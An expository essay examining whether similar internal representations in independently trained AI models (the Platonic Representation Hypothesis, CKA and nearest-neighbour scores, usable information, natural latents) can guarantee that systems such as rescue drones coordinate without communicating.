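# What shared representations can and cannot guarantee for coordination among AI systems

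## The argument from shared representations to coordination

AI models turn each input, such as text or a picture, into a long list of numbers and do the rest of their computation on that list. Researchers who compare models from different developers often find that these lists have much the same structure, even when the models learned from different data. The argument is that if two systems encode the world in similar ways, each should be able to predict what the other will do, and so they should be able to coordinate without exchanging messages.

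The inference matters in practice because systems from competing companies already have to interact. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of self-driving cars from Waymo, Tesla and Wayve on the same roads. A common protocol would settle many of these interactions in advance, but Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *The Collaboration Gap*, doubt that anyone can write one for every situation, and nobody can force it on agents that other parties control. Some of the coordination will have to come from the systems themselves, and shared representations are one possible source.

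### The terms

A model's representation of an input is a list of numbers, much as a weather forecast reduces a morning to a temperature, a wind speed and a chance of rain. Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) explains that each number in a neural network's list records how active one artificial neuron is. A modern model has many thousands of neurons in each layer, or step of the computation. Similar inputs get similar lists, so the numbers for "dog" are close to those for "pet" and "furry" but far from those for "molasses".

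A decision rule is the part of a system that turns a representation into a choice. For example, someone reading the forecast might follow the rule of taking an umbrella if the chance of rain is above 40%.

An invariance is a difference between inputs that leaves the result unchanged, and it can occur in the representation or in the decision based on it. Two mornings with differently shaped clouds may produce the same forecast, which is an invariance of the representation. Forecasts of a 50% and a 90% chance of rain are different but lead the same person to take an umbrella, which is an invariance of the decision.

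Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model. Someone who moves to a windy coast reads the same kind of forecast as before, and soon learns to leave the umbrella at home when it blows. (The post-training that makes a language model into an assistant is fine-tuning in this sense.)

Representations can't simply be compared neuron by neuron across models, because the twelfth neuron in one network has no particular relation to the twelfth in another. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the available measures, defines representational similarity over a fixed set of inputs that both models receive. Most of the measures ignore the order of the neurons, and many also ignore rotations of the full set of representations. Those that ignore both still capture whether inputs that lie close together in one model also lie close together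 in the other.

The remaining terms come from game theory. In a coordination game, each party does best if the parties' choices fit together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives the example of two people who want to have dinner together at one of two restaurants and do not care which. A focal point is a choice that stands out to all parties, so that each expects the others to make it. Friends who lose each other in a railway station may both head for the big clock. The clock has salience, which means that it stands out from the other meeting places for reasons other than a higher payoff.

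### Two drones and six premises

Two rescue drones from different makers are flying over a flooded town, one carrying a water purifier and the other the generator that runs it. They lose radio contact with each other. Using only its own camera, each must choose a landing site, such as the school roof or the football pitch, and the mission succeeds only if both choose the same one. The case is hypothetical, but *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) names search and rescue as a setting where autonomous drones may have to settle on the same choice under time pressure and with incomplete information.

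Write *r* for the step that turns drone A's camera image *x* into a representation, and *d* for its decision rule. Drone A's choice is then *d*(*r*(*x*)). Drone B has its own image and its own parts, so its choice is *d*′(*r*′(*x*′)). The mission needs

*d*(*r*(*x*)) = *d*′(*r*′(*x*′)).

Research on convergence concerns only the resemblance between *r* and *r*′. To get from there to the equation, the argument needs something like these six premises:

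1. Independently trained models converge on similar representations.
2. Similar representations carry the same information about the input.
3. Models with the same information make the same decisions.
4. The models ignore the same differences between inputs, and still do so after each owner's fine-tuning.
5. Among equally good options, the same one is salient to both models, and each can expect this of the other.
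6. All of this holds on the inputs that matter most.

If all six hold without exception, the drones land together.

An extreme case gives the argument some support. Two drones that run the same program on the same image, with no randomness, choose the same site every time, and we don't need a theory of coordination to explain why. According to the argument, good training pushes drones from different makers towards that extreme.

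AI systems from different makers would develop similar representations because the makers' data come from one world. Minyoung Huh and three colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that as data and tasks grow, models need to capture more of the reality behind their data, and that this makes their representations more alike. A more modest version, the *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, compares the process to the evolution of sharks and dolphins, which developed similar shapes under similar pressures, and allows that a change in those pressures could undo the similarity.

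Much of the agreement then follows from competence. Two accurate models must both encode whether the school roof is under water, and two decision rules designed for safe landings have no reason to treat that fact differently. So wherever one site is plainly best, the drones agree because both are right. Each maker's training should also remove the influence of glare, camera tint and angle of approach, since none of these affects whether a roof will carry a drone. The argument depends on this premise more than it seems to, because the drones hover in different places and never receive the same image. Without shared invariances, they would have no common input to agree about. Finally, an owner who fine-tunes a drone for snow or night flights has every reason to leave working perception alone.

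Competence cannot settle ties, such as when the school roof and the football pitch are equally safe. But both models learned from much of the same human text and images, and may well have learned a similar ranking of which options stand out. Two findings support this possibility. *The One-Word Census* (2026) reports that, across 105 models from more than twenty labs, "oak" made up 95% of the answers in one case where many answers were equally valid. Aharon and colleagues found that language models often match or beat people at coordinating without communication.

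Even the premise about high-stakes inputs is fairly defensible. Developers test most thoroughly where failure would do the most harm. Danger also tends to reduce the number of options. For example, if a flood covers most of a town, there may be only one dry roof left, and even two fairly crude models should both choose it.

### Two sources of disagreement

*Dimensions of Disagreement* (Oktar, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes divergence from misalignment, a distinction needed to get from shared information to shared decisions. Divergence is a difference in judgement about the same thing. If one person gives a claim a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.2, their divergence on that claim is 0.7. Misalignment is a difference in how the two represent the thing. (In AI safety, the word usually concerns an AI system's goals.) To measure misalignment, a researcher presents both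 parties with the same items, records how far apart each pair of items lies for each party, and compares the two tables of distances. The raw contents of the representations can differ completely. One person's experience of red might be another's experience of green, but this causes no practical trouble as long as both place red nearer to purple than to green.

The main illustration comes from astronomy. Early sun-centred and earth-centred models of the heavens made similar predictions of where the planets would appear, and astronomers of either school would have given much the same date for an eclipse. Divergence on such questions was small, although the structures behind the answers were quite different. More data did not always bring the schools together. Observers noted that the stars look the same size all year round, and both schools took this as support. Earth-centred astronomers reasoned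 that an observer at the centre is always equally far from the stars, while sun-centred astronomers reasoned that the stars might be so distant that the earth's orbit makes no visible difference.

Oktar and colleagues conclude that divergence and misalignment are correlated, but that neither is necessary or sufficient for the other. Either can prevent the drones from coordinating. Suppose drone A encodes a flooded meadow as something close to a lake, while drone B encodes it as something close to a lawn. This is misalignment, which convergence of representations would fix. Now suppose both drones encode two roofs identically, including their slope and distance from the hospital, but A's maker penalises slope heavily and B's maker penalises distance. The drones diverge even though their representations match, and further convergence between *r* and *r*′ won't help because the problem is the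 difference between *d* and *d*′.

Convergence still has some value to the argument. According to the same paper, misalignment tends to lead to divergence, and the abstract of the published version, *Dimensions of Disagreement* (2024), warns that collaboration strategies that ignore misalignment may fail or even backfire. Similar representations would remove this cause of failure, but for shared information to yield shared decisions, they would have to remove the other cause as well.

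### Similarity, predictability, agreement and coordination

Discussions of convergence easily confuse similarity, predictability, agreement and coordination. Similarity is a relation between representations. A system is predictable if someone can forecast its choices. Two systems agree if they make the same choice, and they coordinate if their choices fit together to produce the result they need.

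Klabunde and colleagues note that networks with seemingly similar representations can give different outputs, and that networks with different representations can give similar outputs, as the two schools of astronomers did when they predicted eclipses.

Whether predictability helps AI systems coordinate depends on who can make the predictions. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that other models' answers about themselves predicted a given model's behaviour better than its own answers did (+0.35 against +0.24 on the study's measure). That is good evidence of shared behaviour, and an analyst who has every model's answers can use it. Drone A, alone over a flooded town, has no such data about drone B. Even perfect data might not be enough for the drones to coordinate. If A leans towards the pitch and B towards the roof, and each correctly predicts the other's leaning and switches to match,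 A lands on the roof and B on the pitch. Both predictions accurately described what the other drone would have done if it had not switched.

Agents that make the same decision can still fail to coordinate. When a phone call drops, the two people reconnect only if one calls back and the other waits. If both call, they get a busy signal, and if both wait, nobody talks, so two people with the same habit fail every time. *ToM2Vec* (2026) describes a similar failure between two agents that share a kitchen and both run the language model Qwen3-8B. Each concludes that it should fetch a dish from the dispenser, and they get in each other's way. Their representations come from the same model, and they fail to coordinate because their decisions agree.

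The drone scenario supports the argument better than this case does, since it requires only matching. But identical models can fail even at tasks where they want the same outcome and can talk freely. Davidson and colleagues gave 32 models small mazes to solve, first alone and then paired with an independent copy of themselves, with each copy seeing about half the cells. Most did significantly worse in pairs, though the drop tended to be smaller for larger models. In one exchange, a copy of grok-3 gave positions as (row, column) and the other copy read them as (column, row). Nothing in the maze favours either order. The copies had identical weights, but their different halves of the map and different places in the conversation were enough to lead them to interpret the coordinates differently.

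### What a guarantee requires

A guarantee is a conclusion that holds in every case meeting stated conditions. A good average is weaker. Suppose the two makers run 1,000 simulated floods and the drones choose the same site in 990 of them. That rate is enough for many purposes, but it does not show what the other ten floods had in common. If all ten had smoke over the town, the drones may fail whenever there is smoke. Klabunde and colleagues caution more generally that two models may agree closely on a test set because the inputs are easy, and that their differences tend to grow on inputs unlike the training data.

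Small numbers of exceptions to each premise also add up. If each of the six premises holds on 95 of every 100 inputs and the exceptions fall independently, all six hold together on about 74. If the exceptions never overlap, the figure is 70. The drones may still match by luck on some of the remaining inputs, but the argument gives no reason to expect it.

A guarantee for the drones would have to specify which images it covers, how similar the representations must be and by which measure, and what the two decision rules do, including how they break ties. It would then need a proof that the equation holds for every pair of drones and images that meets these conditions. Such conditions can be hard to meet. Aharon and colleagues observe that even the existence of a unique focal point depends on strong assumptions, including that the parties rank the options by salience in the same way.

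The premise about salience also requires that each drone can expect the other to choose the salient site. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher David Lewis included a demanding version of this requirement in his account of convention, in which everyone knows the relevant facts, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on. A feeling that one choice is obvious is a poor substitute for this knowledge, since Hayler and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 treated opposite signals as the natural one. Someone must also be able to check that the conditions hold, which is difficult when drone A's maker cannot inspect the inside of drone B.

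## How similar the representations of independently trained models are

Convergence is by far the most measured of the six premises. Researchers have argued about the measurements since 2024, partly because two reasonable ways of scoring similarity can give opposite results.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* argued that neural networks trained on different data, for different purposes and even on different kinds of input, such as text and images, are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of objects. In the analogy, the training data are the shadows, and better models capture more of the reality that produced them.

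Some of the evidence came from earlier work on model stitching. A researcher joins the early layers of one trained network to the later layers of another, trains only a simple connecting layer, and tests whether the hybrid works. If it does, the two networks had compatible representations at the join. Stitching succeeded even between a network trained to recognise objects and one trained to recognise places.

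In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh's group compared 78 vision models. Those that solved more of a standard set of tasks had representations more like one another's, while the weak models' representations differed in many ways. The group then gave 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and the captions to language models. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more the items close together in its representation were also close together in the vision models' representations. But the highest score was 0.16 out of a possible 1, and the paper left open whether the rest was noise or a real difference.

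Huh's group expected training on more data and tasks to make models more alike, because few representations can satisfy many constraints at once. They also expected larger models to be more alike, because these can reach a wider range of representations and so are more likely to find the best one, if there is one. Deep networks also tend towards simple solutions, which leaves large models less room to differ than their size suggests. For an idealised world, the group proved that certain models trained to recognise which observations occur together end up with the same table of similarities, whether they learn from pictures or from words. The proof assumes that each observation captures an event completely, which photos and captions don't do.

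The paper made exceptions for systems built for one narrow purpose and for robotics, which had not yet shown the same convergence. A rescue drone could fall under both. Evidence from robotics is still fairly limited, but in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict how a simulated scene changes after an action, giving each a different ready-made vision component. Networks whose vision component was a transformer, the design behind most current language models, generally became more similar during training. The network with an older convolutional design remained different from the others. Li and colleagues attribute this to architecture, but the convolutional version also planned poorly, with a 26% success rate at pushing an object into place, compared with 90% for the reference model. It may therefore have been one of the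 weak models that differ from all others.

### Two ways of scoring similarity

Suppose drones A and B, and a third drone C, receive the same four photos, and each drone's model reduces a photo to a single number. (Real models produce thousands of numbers per photo, but the steps are the same.)

| Photo | Drone A | Drone B | Drone C |
|---|---|---|---|
| School roof | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Hospital roof | 1 | 4 | 0 |
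| Football pitch | 5 | 5 | 14 |
| Meadow | 6 | 11 | 10 |

Nearest-neighbour overlap is the fraction of a photo's *k* closest neighbours that are the same in both models, averaged over all the photos. With *k* = 1, the two roofs are each other's nearest neighbours in drone A, and so are the pitch and the meadow. In drone B, the school roof's nearest neighbour is still the hospital roof and the meadow's is still the pitch, but the hospital roof (4) and the pitch (5) are now closest to each other. The nearest neighbours in A and B match for two photos out of four, so the overlap is 0.5. In A and C they match for all four, so the overlap is 1. Neighbours chosen at random would give an average overlap of 1/3, because each photo has three possible neighbours. In general, the chance level is *k*/(*n* − 1) for *n* inputs.

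CKA, or centered kernel alignment, compares the overall pattern instead. First subtract from each neuron's values their average over the inputs. Drone A's numbers average 3, so they become −3, −2, 2 and 3, and drone B's become −5, −1, 0 and 6. Then, for each pair of photos, multiply the two lists of numbers term by term and add up the products. For drone A this gives 6 for the two roofs and −9 for the school roof and the meadow. The results for all pairs, including each photo paired with itself, form a table *K* for one model and a table *L* for the other. The score is

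CKA = Σ *K*ᵢⱼ*L*ᵢⱼ / √(Σ *K*ᵢⱼ² × Σ *L*ᵢⱼ²),

where each sum runs over the whole table. The top is large when the same pairs have large entries in both tables, and the bottom scales the result so that identical tables score 1. For A and B, the top comes to 35², or 1,225, and the bottom to 26 × 62, or 1,612, which gives a CKA of 0.76. For A and C it is 0.70.

So drone C is the better match for A by neighbour overlap, and drone B is by CKA. Neither score is wrong, because they measure different kinds of similarity. Neighbour overlap depends only on which *k* neighbours each input has, not on their distances or order. CKA doesn't change if the whole set of representations is shifted, rotated or uniformly enlarged, but it does change if some directions stretch more than others. Neither score shows which differences between inputs a model ignores.

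*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* relied on neighbour overlap partly because CKA gives weight to comparisons that may not matter, such as exactly how different two unrelated things are. An appendix also reported finding only "a very weak trend" with CKA, even among models that take the same kind of input.

### Correcting for chance

Large models' representations can get high similarity scores without having anything in common. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identified two causes.

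Greater width can raise CKA even when two representations are unrelated. Their CKA is above zero and grows roughly with the number of neurons divided by the number of inputs, a ratio that went as high as 8 in the Wikipedia comparison. The chance level of neighbour overlap does not depend on the number of neurons, and it is only about 0.01 with ten neighbours among 1,024 inputs.

Depth can also inflate similarity scores. Researchers rarely know in advance which layers of two models correspond, so they compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the best score. This gives 4 chances of a lucky match for two 2-layer networks and 16,384 for two 128-layer networks.

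Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling the captions so that they no longer matched their pictures, then repeating the whole analysis, including the search for the best layers. Many shuffles give a range of scores that arise by chance. The threshold *τ* is a score that the shuffled data exceed no more than 5% of the time. If a raw score *s* is above the threshold, the calibrated score is (*s* − *τ*)/(1 − *τ*). Otherwise it is zero. For example, a raw score of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.4 becomes about 0.17.

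Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. The researchers therefore proposed an "Aristotelian" hypothesis that models converge on which inputs are near each other, but not on how far apart those inputs are.

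This is a weaker claim than the Platonic one. Two models that agree on all distances must agree on all neighbours, but they can agree on all neighbours and still differ on distances. Drones A and C, for example, have perfect neighbour overlap but a CKA of 0.70. Gröger and colleagues therefore describe their result as refining the Platonic hypothesis, not refuting it.

### Neighbours, distances and trees

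This correction can remove a trend that may be genuine. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plato to Aristotle* that CKA's chance level varies between layers and is highest in layers whose representations vary in many directions. A search for the best score in shuffled data tends to land on those layers, so the threshold can rise faster than the real score as models grow. In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, calibration changed the correlation between size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi and colleagues instead fixed the layers in advance, calibration did not reverse the trend in any of the four families they tested. They conclude that convergence of the overall geometry remains an open question.

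That seems right, though LLaMA-1 contributed only three model sizes. The neighbour trend is also less certain than it looked. In the BLOOMZ family, CKA and neighbour overlap at a middle layer both rose with model size when Shi and colleagues clipped extreme neuron values, as Huh's group had done, but both fell without the clipping. Because the trend's direction depends on how the data were prepared, it is a poor basis for predicting what larger models will do.

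Shi and colleagues more broadly propose ranking criteria of similarity by strength. One criterion is stronger than another if every pair of models that meets the first also meets the second. Agreement on all distances is the strongest, followed by agreement on the order of the distances, and then by agreement on nearest neighbours. Some criteria can't be ranked against each other, so Shi and colleagues call the ordering a lattice. The Platonic claim is about agreement on all distances, but the main evidence for it is agreement on nearest neighbours, which is near the bottom of the lattice.

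You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, dispute the claim that agreement is only local. They compared the models' minimum spanning trees, each of which is the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. The share of links that vision and language models have in common generally rose with capability, even after calibration. The researchers then gave less credit to shared links whose lengths differed between the models. On the strictest setting, a link twice as long in one model as in the other got almost no credit, and the rise with capability flattened out. The same happened with nearest neighbours. They conclude that models converge on which inputs are related, both locally and globally, and much less on how far apart those inputs are.

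The global part of this conclusion is doubtful because the evidence from the trees mostly repeats the evidence from nearest neighbours. A minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour, and Shi and colleagues found that these links made up about 88% of those that the models shared.

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) suggests a possible explanation for why models agree on which inputs are neighbours but not on the distances between them. In its account, each input has a small number of attributes, and a model represents the input roughly by adding up one direction for each attribute. A school roof, for example, might be flat, dry and high. These attributes don't depend on the model, so every model has the same ones to learn, but how heavily a model weights each one depends on its architecture and training.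 The paper proves that, if the errors in this approximation are small enough, inputs with many attributes in common end up close together whatever the exact weights. Different models therefore have nearly the same neighbourhoods, though the distances can still differ.

To test the idea, they extracted attribute-like features from a range of models and found that these features usually matched across models better than the original representations did. The models also agreed more about common words than about rare ones. The pattern suggested that the error shrinks with the square root of a word's frequency, so a word 100 times rarer would have about ten times the error.

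### Coarse and fine agreement

In a small collection, an item's nearest neighbours may not be very similar to it. A photo of a car and its caption may share another car as their closest match because the collection has few cars. With millions of items, a vision model can find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same make. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) found that the overlap between a vision model's and a language model's ten nearest neighbours was 0.135 among 1,024 items and 0.008 among 15 million.

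Shi and colleagues reply that at least part of this fall comes from the change of scale, because an item's ten nearest neighbours among 15 million are much closer to it than its ten nearest among 1,024. This is consistent with Koepke and colleagues' own finding that overlap stays stable if the neighbourhood is always 1% of the collection. Under either interpretation, vision and language models share broad categories but differ on finer distinctions.

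Drones A and B both use cameras, so comparisons between models with the same kind of input are more relevant to them. In the same enlarged collections, Koepke and colleagues measured higher but still incomplete overlaps, from 0.35 to 0.62, for pairs of vision models and pairs of language models. Shi and colleagues compared pairs of different vision models on collections of 256 to 16,384 images, and the typical rate of decline implies that overlap falls by more than half across that range. Overlap hardly fell between copies of one language model trained from different random starting points. Models from two competing drone makers are likely to resemble the pairs of different vision models.

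Results for language models conflict, so there is no single figure for how similar they are. Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, compared how 16 models rank the distances between passages of ordinary web text. The correlation between models was about 0.53 over all pairs of passages but only about 0.10 over the closest neighbours. Correlations over a narrow range of distances tend to be low anyway, so 0.10 probably exaggerates the disagreement. Koepke and colleagues found correlations of 0.94 to 0.98 between six language models on descriptions of images within a single category, such as one breed of dog. Wu and Khosla included older models such as GPT-2 and used far more varied texts, which may explain some of the gap.

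Wu and Khosla note that their result does not contradict the Aristotelian hypothesis. Gröger's group found that agreement on neighbours grows as models become more capable, and this agreement can grow while remaining lower than agreement on the broad layout.

### Similar structure and shared content

Some philosophers object that even perfect similarity would not show that two models represent the same thing. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, draw on a problem from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose a state in someone's brain becomes active whenever they see a dog, and also when they see a horse in bad light. Correlation cannot settle whether the state represents dogs or represents both dogs and badly lit horses, because the state correlates with both. On one influential view, the answer depends on the state's function, including what the rest of the system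 does with it. CKA and neighbour overlap compare patterns of states and do not measure function. Landau and Keren conclude that the evidence is compatible with the more modest claim that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures.

*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models share a semantic structure but raises a further objection to the Platonic account of it. The paper argues that a statistical model of reality, as Huh's group defined it, is not a representation, so representations cannot converge on it.

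Much of this doesn't matter for coordination. Suppose both drones have a state that is active for dry roofs and also for roofs under a few centimetres of still water. The drones may land together on a wet roof, and their agreement doesn't depend on what the state really represents. The point about function is harder to dismiss, because what a drone does with a state depends on its decision rule.

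### The defence of convergence

Defenders of the Platonic hypothesis can answer several of these criticisms. Koepke and colleagues had reported that recent language models that score higher on tests of reasoning and knowledge no longer agree more with vision models, as earlier ones did. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, attribute this to the captions used. With short, noisy Wikipedia captions, the correlation between a language model's score on a general-knowledge test and its agreement with a vision model was 0.46. With detailed captions written by people, it was 0.66, and it was still 0.59 after the researchers cut those captions to a tenth of their length, so length alone does not explain the improvement.

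Better data also raised the agreement. On two datasets of human-written captions, Herbst and colleagues measured overlaps above 0.3 between separately trained vision and language models. This was higher than the overlap within CLIP and SigLIP 2, whose makers had trained the image and text components together so that they would match. The 0.16 figure therefore looks less like a sign of failure than it did in 2024. However, the comparison still used ten neighbours among 1,024 items, so it supports only agreement at the coarse scale, which the critics accept.

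Defenders can also point out that exact distances may not matter if a simple conversion makes two representations interchangeable. A linear map, which computes each number in one representation as a weighted sum of the numbers in the other, can undo the kind of stretching that lowers CKA. *Ventriloquist LLMs* (2026) reports that such maps between independently trained language models transfer the ability to classify texts and, in some cases, to generate them. The survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes similar maps that carry learned features from small language models to large ones.

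This is good evidence that the models hold much of the same information in a similar arrangement. It is less useful to two drones that have lost contact, because someone has to fit the map beforehand using both models' representations of the same inputs. Competing makers may be unable or unwilling to do that.

The evidence supports the claim that capable, general-purpose models that take the same kind of input agree substantially on which familiar inputs are broadly alike. This is a narrower premise than the one the argument began with. Herbst and colleagues found that, at their best-matching layers, such models shared about half of each item's ten nearest neighbours among roughly a thousand items. The last layer, which produces the model's output, was never the best match. Agreement is weaker on exact distances, fine distinctions and rare words, and whether it will keep growing with scale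 is unsettled. We can expect both drones to place the school roof closer to the hospital roof than to the river. But they may well differ on whether it is closer to the hospital roof or to the roof of the sports hall, and that difference could affect a landing decision.

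## What similar representations do guarantee

Suppose better training removed the remaining differences, so that both drones encoded the town in the same way. We could then prove some useful conclusions, starting with the second premise, that similar representations carry the same information about the input. But the proofs require a stricter kind of similarity than the usual scores measure, and they don't cover the drones' choices.

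### Equal information about the input

Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, define similarity by what two representations reveal, whatever their geometry. Information here means a reduction in uncertainty, and one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. Write *X* for the input and *Z*₁ and *Z*₂ for two models' representations of it. The two are representationally similar, in this strict sense, if

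*I*(*X*; *Z*₂ | *Z*₁) = *I*(*X*; *Z*₁ | *Z*₂) = 0.

The first term is how much someone who already has *Z*₁ would learn about the input from *Z*₂, and the second is the reverse. If both are zero, the two representations contain the same information about the input. Functional similarity is the same condition with the input replaced by a task *Y*, such as telling whether the school roof is dry.

Representational similarity in this sense implies functional similarity for every task whose answer the input determines. Suppose drone A's representation contains all the information about an image that drone B's does, and the image determines whether the roof is dry. Then B's representation can't add anything about the roof, because that would also add information about the image. The same reasoning applies with the drones swapped, so both representations contain the same information about the roof.

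Two representations can match on a task without matching on the input. For example, A's model may retain information about a roof's colour and B's about its texture, while both retain the same information about the depth of the water on it. Representations that match on a detailed task also match on any coarser version of it. If both contain the same information about the depth in centimetres, they also contain the same information about whether it is under five centimetres. Almudévar and Ortega checked this on photographs with 100 narrow categories and 20 broad ones. With rare exceptions, pairs of models matched at least as well on the broad categories as on the narrow ones.

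So the second premise is true of strict similarity but not of CKA or neighbour overlap. In the four-photo example, drones A, B and C each gave the photos four different numbers. Each number identifies its photo, so the three representations contain identical information, although the CKA between A and B was only 0.76. Suppose a fourth drone, D, gives 0 to both roofs and 5 to both the football pitch and the meadow. D's numbers don't distinguish the two roofs, yet its neighbour overlap with A is a perfect 1 and its CKA with A is 0.96. (After centring, A's numbers are −3, −2, 2 and 3 and D's are −2.5, −2.5, 2.5 and 2.5, which gives 625/650.) D therefore matches A better than B does on both scores, even though B contains all of A's information and D does not.

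### What a decision rule can extract

Representations that contain equal information do not necessarily lead to equal predictions. Under Almudévar and Ortega's definition, the predictions would be equivalent given perfect decision rules, which extract everything that a representation contains, but real decision rules are more limited.

Suppose four roofs tilt by −8, −2, 2 and 8 degrees, where a minus sign means a tilt to the left, and anything beyond 5 degrees either way is too steep. Drone A represents a roof by its signed tilt. Drone B uses two numbers, one for the size of the tilt and one for its direction. Either representation can be worked out from the other, so they contain the same information. Each drone has a linear reader, which multiplies each number by a weight, adds a constant and converts the total into a probability that the roof is too steep. B's reader can identify the steep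 roofs by putting weight only on the size. A's reader can't identify them, because any weight that raises the probability for the roof at 8 degrees lowers it for the roof at −8, and both are too steep. Its average loss is lowest when it answers 50% for every roof.

Almudévar and Ortega express this with a quantity called usable information, which other researchers had introduced in 2020. For a family of readers *V*, it is

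*I*ᵥ(*Z* → *Y*) = *H*ᵥ(*Y*) − *H*ᵥ(*Y* | *Z*).

The first term on the right is the lowest average loss that any reader in the family can reach without the representation, and the second is the lowest that any can reach with the representation. For drone A both terms are 1 bit, so the usable information about steepness is zero. For drone B the second term is zero, so the usable information is 1 bit. A reader that could square the tilt would get 1 bit from drone A's representation too.

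Two representations are also guaranteed to be functionally similar for limited readers if the family contains lossless conversions between them in both directions, and applying any two of its members in sequence always gives another member. No linear conversion connects the two encodings of tilt, so this version of the guarantee doesn't cover them.

Almudévar and Ortega tested the prediction by stitching together pairs of networks from a pool of 58 image models. As the similarity of two representations approached its maximum, the chance that the stitched network kept more than 95% of the original accuracy approached 1. Many pairs with low similarity also kept that much accuracy. All the comparisons were between networks of the same general type, and none involved transformers, so the experiment is weak evidence about drones from competing makers.

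Two representations can be stitched without loss in both directions and still contain different information about the task. The paper argues otherwise, but stitching compares only average losses. Suppose half the roofs are wet, and each drone has a moisture sensor that is right 90% of the time, with errors independent of the other's. Swapping one sensor's reading for the other's doesn't change the average loss. But the readings differ on 18 roofs in every 100, and when they agree they are right about 99% of the time, so each reading adds information to the other. The main guarantee doesn't depend on the paper's claim, but the mistake matters for coordination because two equally accurate drones could disagree about 18% of the roofs.

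CKA provides a guarantee of a kind because it equals an average over tasks, as Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) proved in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*. Each task assigns a target number to every input. For each representation, a linear reader is fitted to reproduce those targets as closely as possible, with a penalty on large weights. CKA is the average alignment between the two readers' outputs over random tasks with uncorrelated targets, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

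A high CKA therefore means that the best linear readers of two representations tend to agree, but they can still disagree on a particular task. Drone D's average agreement with A is high, yet its best reader gives the same output for both roofs when the task is to tell them apart. Harvey and colleagues also define a worst-case score, the lowest agreement on any task, which is closer to what a guarantee for the drones would need. Even that score compares only the best possible readers, and a drone's maker may have installed a different one.

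### Natural latents

All these results assume that both models receive the same input. The drones never do, so they need concepts that stay the same when the viewpoint changes. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives conditions under which an agent can be sure that another agent has an equivalent of one of its concepts, whatever the other's internal model looks like. The conditions concern latent variables, which are quantities that a model uses to explain its observations but does not observe directly.

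The temperature of a gas is an example of a natural latent, a variable with two properties. Suppose a sealed container of gas at equilibrium is divided into well-separated chunks that each hold a great many molecules. Anyone who measures one chunk precisely can work out the temperature of the whole container. Wentworth and Lorell call this property redundancy, because every chunk contains the information. The second property is mediation, which means that once you know the temperature, you learn nothing more about the molecules in one chunk from the positions and speeds of those in another. Temperature has both properties only approximately, but the approximation is very good.

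The theorem is about two agents, Alice and Bob, who each have a probabilistic model of the same two observations, *X*₁ and *X*₂. It has two conditions:

1. Alice and Bob divide the observations up in the same way and assign the same probability to every combination of values.
2. Alice's latent mediates between *X*₁ and *X*₂ in her model, and Bob's latent does so in his.

Under these conditions, Alice can guarantee that Bob's latent determines hers, whichever latent Bob uses, if and only if hers is natural. Bob's latent need not be natural. For example, he might measure temperature on an unfamiliar scale and combine it with the exact state of one chunk, and some function would still recover Alice's temperature from his variable.

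The "if" part has a short proof. Alice's latent is redundant, so she could compute it from *X*₁ alone or *X*₂ alone and always get the same result. Bob's latent mediates, so the two results are independent given its value. Two quantities that are independent and always equal must be constant, so the results cannot vary once Bob's value is fixed. Each value of Bob's latent therefore corresponds to only one value of Alice's, and a translation exists.

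The "only if" part holds because Bob could use *X*₁ itself as his latent. It mediates trivially, since someone who knows *X*₁ has nothing left to learn about it from *X*₂. Alice's guarantee has to cover this case, so *X*₁ alone must determine her latent. Bob could also use *X*₂, so *X*₂ alone must determine her latent too. Together, these two requirements are redundancy.

Small errors in mediation and redundancy weaken the theorem's conclusion only slightly. In an example from Wentworth and Lorell, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then does the same again. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The second batch nearly always shows which side was more common in the first, with an average remaining uncertainty of 0.058 bits. The theorem then implies that the bias determines the more common side to within about 0.12 bits.

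To apply the theorem to the drones, let *X*₁ be drone A's image and *X*₂ be drone B's. Suppose the two images have only the flood level in common. Either drone can determine it from its own image, and once it is known, the rest of one image doesn't help predict the other. The flood level is then a natural latent. If the drones also make the same predictions about the images, each has a concept of the flood level that translates into the other's, and each can find the level without seeing the other's image. This partly solves the problem of different viewpoints.

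The theorem doesn't cover everything that matters for landing, because much of it is not redundant across the two images. If only A can see a crack in the school roof, B's image does not determine whether the crack exists, so the theorem guarantees nothing about it. Two images may also share information in a patchy way that no natural latent captures. An exact natural latent exists only if something that each image fully determines on its own accounts for everything the two have in common.

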